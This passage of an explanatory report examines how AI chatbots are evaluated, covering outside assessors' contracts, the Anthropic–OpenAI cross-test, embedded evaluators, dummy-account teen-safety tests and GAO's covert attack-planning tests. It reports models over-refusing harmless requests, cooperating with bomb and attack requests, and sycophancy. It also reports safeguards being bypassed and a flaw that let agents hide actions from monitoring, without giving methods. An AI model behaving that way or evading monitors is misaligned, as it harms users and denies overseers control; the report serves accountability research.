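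Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, and the company reviews what they want to publish. METR opened its account of GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. OpenAI does therefore let critical evaluators publish, but we can't tell from these examples how many reports it has changed or blocked.

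OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers, which seem to come from more than one agreement. In one excerpt, a tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and both the tester's own work and the terms of the contract count as OpenAI's confidential information. The confidentiality rules in another are looser. They expire after two years, except for trade secrets, and don't cover noncommercial research on a version that OpenAI has released to the public.

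Even the looser terms restrict the publication of results from unreleased versions. If a tester uses a helpful-only model that is never released to the public, the results stay confidential even after the ordinary version comes out, until OpenAI approves their publication or the two years have passed. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a tester might have obtained weapon instructions from the unprotected model. But the same terms also cover results that are merely embarrassing, and no other outsider can repeat the test to check them.

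### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Competitors can also test each other by agreement. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August, about four weeks after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of contract.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it compared with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies gave access through their developer interfaces and relaxed some of the filters outside the models that would have interrupted the tests. The models' trained refusals stayed in place.

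Anthropic's largest test used a Claude-based agent that played the user and invented a situation for the tested model. In one case, the agent gave the model control of a city's water supply during a drought. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations. The scores on harmful requests came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more than Anthropic expected when their standing instructions encouraged it. They helped simulated users who wanted to make bombs or plan attacks on sporting events, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. OpenAI's o3 was much more resistant and matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. But it refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy,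 or telling users what they want to hear.

The result for o4-mini is less clear. In their summary, Bowman and colleagues rate it at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but they later group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse in many respects, including cooperation with misuse. Someone who read only the summary would think better of the model than the detailed results support.

OpenAI (2025), in turn, found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. A model that refuses this often makes fewer false claims but leaves unanswered many questions it could have got right. VentureBeat's summary of the exercise was that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted jailbreaks.

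Anthropic used Claude both to create the conversations and to grade them, and has since warned other researchers about this arrangement. The grader usually couldn't see which company's model it was scoring, and it gave o3 high marks, so simple favouritism doesn't explain the main result. Favouritism might still have made Claude look somewhat better than GPT-4o. Bowman and colleagues caution that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

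Anthropic's testers didn't attempt precise comparisons between their company and OpenAI, partly because Anthropic knows its own models better. They had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with their tools, and any test that required access to a model's private reasoning. OpenAI gave that access to several of the organisations that tested GPT-5 the same year, so companies may share less with a rival than with a specialist evaluator. Both companies tested models rather than products, so Anthropic's results don't show how ChatGPT would behave.

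This exercise is the clearest precedent for AI companies testing their competitors. But it depended on cooperation that a covert test can't have. Each company adjusted its filters for the other, and they exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to some of the systems its staff use. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture a few days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems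 before the assessors publish them.

OpenAI had already tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had company escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building.

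The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a finished model would have been very unlikely to find it. OpenAI got a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They also hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards.

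Inside access doesn't help much if evaluators lack the time to use it. Three researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In September, after the companies' pledges, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the general problem that someone still has to make sure evaluators' results are useful once they have access.

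On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ widely.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
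| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's terms are the best documented. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that a developer should state its safety claims and let evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has four such claims, for example that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. This approach requires the evaluator to answer a definite question or admit that it couldn't, but a danger outside the agreed claims can go unexamined.

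Apollo's team can send prompts to intermediate checkpoints and look at training code, data and results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not solely because the information looks bad. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do in the summer.

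Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo might be able to establish that from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

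Many safety researchers thought the new programme fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

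OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because an ordinary employee can ask a colleague an awkward question without the company's permission.

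Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes what seems to me a reasonable middle view.

He welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

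By 4 December the pilot's scope was in dispute again. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. If the pilot ended this way, it would not show that the models are safe, but the public would know why it was inconclusive.

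### Can an evaluator be independent?

Critics of these arrangements worry that even an honest report can mislead if the company has kept the worrying part out of scope. They mostly don't accuse the evaluators of dishonesty. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them.

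AI companies defend their limits on outside testers mainly on security grounds. They worry that evaluators could reveal valuable unreleased models and training methods to rivals. The worry is reasonable, since the same few organisations often work with several developers. It justifies background checks, company-owned devices and removing technical details from public reports. It is a weaker reason for companies to choose which employees an evaluator can interview, because an on-site interview under a non-disclosure agreement reveals little to a competitor.

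Outside evaluators have ties to AI companies. Accenture, which is supposed to scrutinise Anthropic, also has a business relationship with it to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

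Other critics suspect the opposite bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI disasters. An evaluator with that background might be too quick to see danger, while one that depends on a company's goodwill might be too slow. The two biases won't reliably cancel out, so readers need to know about both.

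Evaluators with no ties to AI companies would be hard to find. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, added that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules are more realistic than searching for evaluators with no such ties.

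The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also test AI systems. Rumman Chowdhury made a similar case at a 2024 workshop, criticising a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) records that many speakers wanted legal protection for outside testers, shared terms and more standard methods. Evaluators who don't need an invitation can choose their own questions, but they usually lack the checkpoints, reasoning and internal records that a company can provide.

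### Levels of assurance

Because outside assessments differ so much, Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) have proposed grading audits of frontier AI companies on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. The levels range from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

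A scale like this would help readers distinguish an audit based on a few days with a finished model from one based on months inside a company. It would also make it harder for a developer to get credit for a thorough audit after paying for a quick one. But someone would have to decide which level an audit had reached, and that person would need to know what the company had withheld.

"Assurance" also has an accounting meaning that affects what evaluators need to see. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) explains that an audit checks a company's statements and records, while assurance also examines the processes behind them. For AI, the paper takes audits to focus on a system's results, mostly after release, and assurance to continue throughout its development.

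Their method includes interviews with everyone involved in a system, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and asked six experts for their views. Those trials don't show how well it would work at a frontier AI company. But if assurance depends on learning how people built a system, OpenAI's limits on whom its assessors can interview matter more than its limits on what they can take out of the building.

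## Why do watchdogs and governments test with dummy accounts, and what have they found?

Outsiders who can't get a company's invitation to test its chatbot, or don't want one, can open a dummy account under an invented identity without telling the company. They can then test the finished product with whatever safeguards the company has switched on, and nobody at the company can choose the questions or approve the results. Watchdog groups have mostly used dummy accounts to find out what chatbots tell teenagers, and Meta's contractors later did the same with its rivals' chatbots. US government auditors have used them to find out what chatbots tell someone planning an attack. Whether the law and the companies' terms allow such tests is a separate question.

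### How a dummy-account test works

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, ran a typical test on ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, which O'Brien and Ortutay reported on. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They opened a free account for each, entered an age of 13 and a US location, and kept the default settings, except that they stopped OpenAI from training on the conversations.

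The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona in advance. They recorded the screen for up to two hours while they worked through the list, pressed the chatbot when it refused, and followed some of its suggestions for what to discuss next. Afterwards they labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

The choices at each step affect the result. The persona determines which safeguards should apply. A fixed script lets someone else repeat the questions, but real users respond to the chatbot's answers, so testers usually improvise as well. This makes the test more realistic but harder to repeat. The score depends on how the testers define harm, so an answer that explains a drug's effects and ends with a warning could count as harmful or harmless.

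The method comes from studies of discrimination. In a housing audit, for example, a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes ask about the same flat, and researchers compare what the landlord tells them. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig et al., 2014) discussed how to apply such audits to online platforms. In one design, the "sock puppet" audit, software poses as users.

In a housing audit, the two testers differ in race and little else, so a difference in how the landlord treats them is good evidence of discrimination. Chatbot tests often lack this kind of comparison. CCDH had no matching adult accounts, so its test could show that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to a user registered as 13, but not whether it was any more careful with her than with a 30-year-old.

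### What an account reaches that a developer interface doesn't

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, explains that the product is a set of instructions, filters and features rather than a separate model. OpenAI turns these on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, so a test through the developer interface would miss most of them.

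Age settings are the clearest example. Common Sense Media opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and its testers wrote as young adolescents for a week, mentioning middle school, puberty and needing a parent to drive them. They sent 982 prompts, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*. OpenAI has said it can estimate a user's age from such signals, but none of the accounts moved into the teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this failure, because the model recognised the user's age but the product did not act on it.

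An account also builds up a history of what the user has said. One tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Parental alerts are even harder to test from outside the product, because a tester needs two linked accounts to receive one.

Testers found some failures that few people would think to look for. Deep into a conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the tester preferred, as part of its routine product research. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked the tester to rate the app.

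Finally, an account lets the tester see whether the company reacts. OpenAI's policies warn that it may act against users who break its rules, but CCDH reported no action against the accounts it used. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat histories. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the auditors couldn't tell whether the deletions were safety measures or errors.

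The main weakness of testing from outside is that the tester can't tell why an alert didn't arrive. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. The software may have missed the conversation, a reviewer may have decided it wasn't serious, or the alerts may not have been active yet.

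### The CCDH test: three teenagers and 1,200 responses

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) reported that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 scripted prompts in three dummy accounts. The first harmful answer came within two minutes of registration. OpenAI required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the researchers only had to type in a birth date.

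News reports mostly led with a different number, that more than half of 1,200 responses were dangerous. Those responses came through OpenAI's developer interface, not from the three accounts. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to a version of GPT-4o chosen to match the one in ChatGPT. They labelled 638 of the responses harmful, or 53%. The share was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for substance abuse and 44% for suicide and self-harm. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

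Education Week (2025) confused the two parts of the study, reporting that the 1,200 responses came from the fake teenagers' conversations. They came through the developer interface, which had no registered age to act on, so the 53% describes how a model answered a list of questions. The evidence about how ChatGPT treats a 13-year-old's account comes from three long conversations. Education Week also wrote that 47% of the harmful responses led to a message encouraging further harmful behaviour. CCDH claimed only that 47% of them included a suggestion for continuing the conversation, and that some of those suggestions encouraged harm.

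The 1,200 responses are also less informative than 1,200 independent tests would be, because repeating a prompt mostly produced the same result. Through the developer interface, 24 of the 60 prompts never produced a harmful response in 20 attempts. The other 36 prompts therefore accounted for all 638 harmful responses, which were about 89% of the 720 responses to those prompts.

For that reason, the effective sample size is closer to 60 than to 1,200. If all 1,200 responses were independent, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If we count prompts instead, the margin is 11 to 13 points. That margin still assumes the prompts were a random sample of the questions vulnerable teenagers ask, but the researchers wrote them to cover known dangers. CCDH was right that the failures were easy to reproduce, but it had less basis for treating 53% as a measure of how often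 ChatGPT fails.

ChatGPT failed on 45 prompts in the dummy accounts and 36 through the developer interface, even though the researchers tried each prompt 20 times through the interface. CCDH suspected that hidden instructions in the consumer product made ChatGPT more willing to comply. The way the accounts were tested may also explain the difference, because the researchers pressed ChatGPT after refusals and each conversation built on what had come before. Either way, a test that used only single prompts through the developer interface would have underestimated what a persistent teenager could get.

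### Four chatbots and slow conversations

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Two months later, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It covers 13 conditions that affect teenagers, including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. The psychiatrists based the test scenarios on their experience treating patients.

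The testers used both single prompts and longer conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually. The chatbots often responded well to a single clear statement, and they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. They did much worse in longer conversations, where they missed signs of hallucinations, paranoia or disordered eating and often offered a physical or lifestyle explanation instead.

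Cisco later found a similar gap when its testers tried to break the models' protections. In the Stanford scenarios, the safeguards failed without any attack, when simulated teenagers described their problems indirectly, as teenagers do. Such users should be the easiest to protect.

The study is less useful for comparing companies. The testers used teen accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, but Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults and offered no teen protections to test. Including Claude was still reasonable, because a teenager can lie about their age to use it. The testers also looked only at the chatbots' replies and didn't check whether parental alerts worked. Common Sense Media checked the alerts the following year.

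### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, Common Sense Media had just finished testing ChatGPT on teen accounts. It repeated the same prompts on similar accounts between 25 August and 28 September. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half of them before the launch, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

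This design is closer to a housing audit than CCDH's, because it compares two versions of a product on the same questions. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts should lead ChatGPT to suggest a hotline, a professional or some other medical help. For accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the table gives the share of those 201 prompts on which ChatGPT did each thing listed.

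| ChatGPT's response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any of the three kinds of help | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline referrals is a little over two standard errors with 201 prompts, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The fall from 77% to 74% is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. ChatGPT named a hotline for 63% of the depression prompts before the launch and 3% after it, but for substance use prompts the share rose from 4% to 58%.

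Common Sense acknowledges that it can't attribute these changes to the teen mode. OpenAI may have also changed the underlying model between July and September, in which case the testers saw the combined effect of both changes. They could have separated the effects by running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods. If hotline referrals had fallen on those accounts too, the teen settings would be an unlikely cause.

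The assessment also found that ChatGPT consistently refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Tom Siegel, as saying that answers in a crisis had become shorter and "have a better substance". The reviewers also checked for unnecessary referrals, much as Anthropic recommends checking for unnecessary refusals. ChatGPT suggested crisis help on 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed it.

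### The three-hour dispute

The most contested finding is that no parent account received an alert in Common Sense Media's tests. The group created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. Its testers used four personas, two involving suicide or self-harm and two involving eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures.

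The institute received four alerts in its broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about mental health. Two came before the launch, on an account that had received 990 prompts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, on an account that had received 450 prompts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Common Sense concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a particular message is.

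OpenAI offered another explanation when it reviewed a draft of the assessment. It told Common Sense that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). The company argued in a statement to Marketplace that, if so, the tests wouldn't establish whether the alerts work as designed (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). OpenAI also thought a technical issue might have delayed messages, according to Engadget.

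Common Sense checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion. Before testing, it had also confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

OpenAI's objection holds for accounts within the three hours, because missing alerts aren't evidence of how well a system works if it isn't running yet. But the objection doesn't explain the missing alerts on accounts linked for longer, and OpenAI said only that the bulk of the testing "may" have come too early. We need to know how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, but in its note on the dispute, Common Sense reports only that there were some.

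The institute's own explanation is also uncertain. The accounts that produced alerts after the launch had long histories, but they had also been in use for weeks and were on a paid plan, while the new accounts were free. Any of these differences could matter. Timing may also have affected the results for the eating-disorder personas, because OpenAI didn't switch on alerts for that subject until 10 September. Even an explicit conversation before that date couldn't have triggered one.

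Even if OpenAI is entirely right about the delay, the test showed that a mother who links her son's account because she is worried about him tonight may get no warning for the first three hours. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after Common Sense had sent it the draft. An invited tester might have learned about the delay at the start and designed a better test, but might never have discovered that OpenAI hadn't told parents.

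The dispute over the three-hour delay also doesn't affect most of the assessment, including its findings on hotline referrals, the failure to recognise young users on adult accounts, and the study mode, which is meant to help with homework without simply giving answers. OpenAI lets parents set hours during which new chats start in this mode, but a teenager can leave it by deleting a short tag from the message box. ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

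### Who pays the watchdog

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropic and industry sources, including the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls OpenAI) and companies whose products it evaluates. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*, Common Sense discloses this funding and describes its evaluations as independent. So a tester can avoid asking a company for access and still depend on it for income.

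If funding from OpenAI's parent biased the institute, the bias would most likely favor ChatGPT, but the institute gave ChatGPT its worst possible rating. That is some evidence that the funding didn't determine this rating. It is weaker evidence about the institute's reviews in general, since a funder can also influence which products a watchdog examines or how often.

Common Sense also has an interest on the other side. It sponsored Adam's Law, a California law on chatbots and children that takes effect in July 2027, so it has a reason to show that companies need the law. Its assessment found that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements. OpenAI also endorsed the law, so the two sides agree on more than the argument over alerts suggests. Common Sense published the test dates, account settings and persona descriptions, which helps with both kinds of bias because readers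 can look for flaws in the test themselves.

### The US government's covert tests

GAO was testing covertly long before chatbots existed. Its *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities* (2007) describes a team, created in 2005, that probed federal agencies for weaknesses at Congress's request. The team wanted to see how agencies handled threats under "live" conditions, and an agency that knew about a test could have prepared for it. Afterwards, GAO told officials about the covert test, shared the results and, if necessary, suggested remedies.

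In spring 2026 GAO applied the approach to AI tools that companies sell to the public, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could use such tools to threaten national security or cause economic harm. The report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the design. GAO chose four widely used platforms based on survey and web traffic data: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to an economic-damage scenario. Investigators posed as ordinary users and ran one test on each platform, without telling the developers.

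All four platforms had some protections, such as refusing requests or removing information. The investigators got past these protections every time and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing per platform. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to assemble plans, then checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and consultations with experts. The chatbots made some factual errors, but GAO judged the plans "largely viable", without claiming that an attack would have succeeded.

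GAO withheld its investigators' prompts and methods and didn't say which platform produced which results. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports that the agency had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. The secrecy is easy to justify, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests and readers from judging how much skill the investigators needed.

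### What the four companies answered

GAO replied to several of the companies' comments. Anthropic pointed out that the tests covered only one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed with all three points, according to MeriTalk.

Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search, which is what human uplift studies try to measure. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring whether AI made the work faster was outside its investigation's scope. The tests therefore show that the safeguards let dangerous information through, a failure by the companies' own rules, but they didn't measure how much more dangerous the chatbots make someone who already has a search engine.

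OpenAI's main objection was that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what came from the investigators, their outside research and GAO's own analysis. The objection is serious because the investigators did draw on other sources. GAO referred OpenAI to further detail in its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, so at least that company had much more information than the public did.

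OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO's report doesn't include an independent check of this result. Replaying old prompts is an easier test than the original, because an investigator who meets a refusal tries something else, while a replay sends the next message on the list regardless of the model's answer. The result suggests that Astra resists the particular conversations that worked on an older model, but it doesn't show how Astra would do against the same investigators with another 12 hours.

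Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had since improved every layer of its technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The companies are right that you can't judge the products on sale in November by results from the spring. But the public was using the tested versions in the spring, and each company had decided its own were safe enough to sell.

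Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked for any further details GAO could share, so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. A company can't prepare for a covert test, but it has to be able to reproduce a problem to fix it. GAO's old practice of briefing an agency after a covert operation kept the test a surprise while still helping the agency fix what GAO found.

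### What one success can show

GAO ran one test on each platform, and each succeeded, but a single success is compatible with almost any true success rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time.

Suppose a team with similar skills and up to 12 hours would succeed against a platform with probability *p*. The probability of one success in one attempt is then *p*. An exact 95% interval excludes values of *p* so low that a result at least this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time, so the lower limit is 2.5%. The upper limit is 100%, because a success is never evidence against a high success rate.

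For *n* successes in *n* attempts, the lower limit is the value of *p* for which *p*ⁿ = 0.025. If an event never happens in *n* attempts, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). The table applies these formulas to the GAO tests and to the dispute over parental alerts.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 successful attack test out of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 4 successful attack tests out of 4 | 39.8% to 100% |
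| 0 alerts on 12 accounts | 0% to 26.5% |
| 0 alerts on 4 accounts | 0% to 60.2% |

The second row looks much stronger than the first because it treats the four platforms as if they shared one success rate. There is no good reason to assume that, since they have different safeguards and were tested with different scenarios. GAO was right to agree that its numbers don't support comparisons, because four separate intervals from 2.5% to 100% can't show that one chatbot is safer than another.

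Each attempt in the GAO tests was a long effort by trained investigators who kept going after refusals. The success rate therefore applies to efforts of that kind. Like the red-teaming figures in the New Mexico case against Meta, it isn't the rate in ordinary use.

A single success disproves any claim that the safeguards always hold. For deliberate attacks, this may be most of what a government needs to know, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 2.5% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). Suspending accounts should lower that figure by making repeated attempts harder, but the one suspension GAO reported came after the testing was over.

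A vulnerable teenager's risk depends on how often the safeguards fail in conversations like hers, whereas an attacker is searching for the one conversation in a hundred that gets through. Estimating such a failure rate to within 10 percentage points can take nearly 100 independent trials. That is feasible with short scripted conversations, but at up to 12 hours each, the trials would have taken GAO more than 1,000 hours per platform.

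The last two rows of the table show why the linking times matter in the ChatGPT for Teens dispute. If 12 accounts had been linked for long enough, the test would be strong evidence that alerts reach parents in well under a third of such conversations. If only four had, OpenAI could still claim a rate of up to 60%. Common Sense could settle most of this by linking 20 new accounts, waiting a day and running the same conversations again. If no alerts arrived, the upper limit on the alert rate would fall to about 17%, and the three-hour delay could no longer explain their absence.

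## Was Meta's months-long test of rival chatbots standard practice?

Before WIRED exposed Meta's project in June 2026, reporters and watchdogs had posed as children to test chatbots, and AI companies were already comparing their products with their rivals'. Meta's contractors did both at once, so whether this was standard practice depends on whether the precedents for each part also justify the combination.

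### Project Cannes

WIRED drew on internal documents and interviews with five people familiar with the project, according to Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini*. Covalen managed the project, which was called Cannes internally. The Los Angeles Times' *AI job disruption has come for Ireland’s technology sector* (2026) describes Covalen as an outsourcing company whose staff moderate content and train AI models for its major client, Meta.

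Hundreds of contractors opened accounts with birth dates that made the users under 18, sent text and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. The accounts had throwaway Gmail and Outlook addresses and a shared password, according to Mint's *Meta asked contractors to pose as teens to test ChatGPT, Gemini*. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so if several contractors used the same account, one person's prompts could have affected the replies to another's. It isn't clear whether Covalen guarded against this.

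In one round that ended in August 2025, the contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts, though that total may count the same question three times if it went to three chatbots. WIRED also saw a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 were about sex or romance. Others involved drugs, profanity or racial slurs. Many were written as if by a child in distress, though at least one was an ordinary question about a relationship. The images included pills, knives, nooses and a medical illustration.

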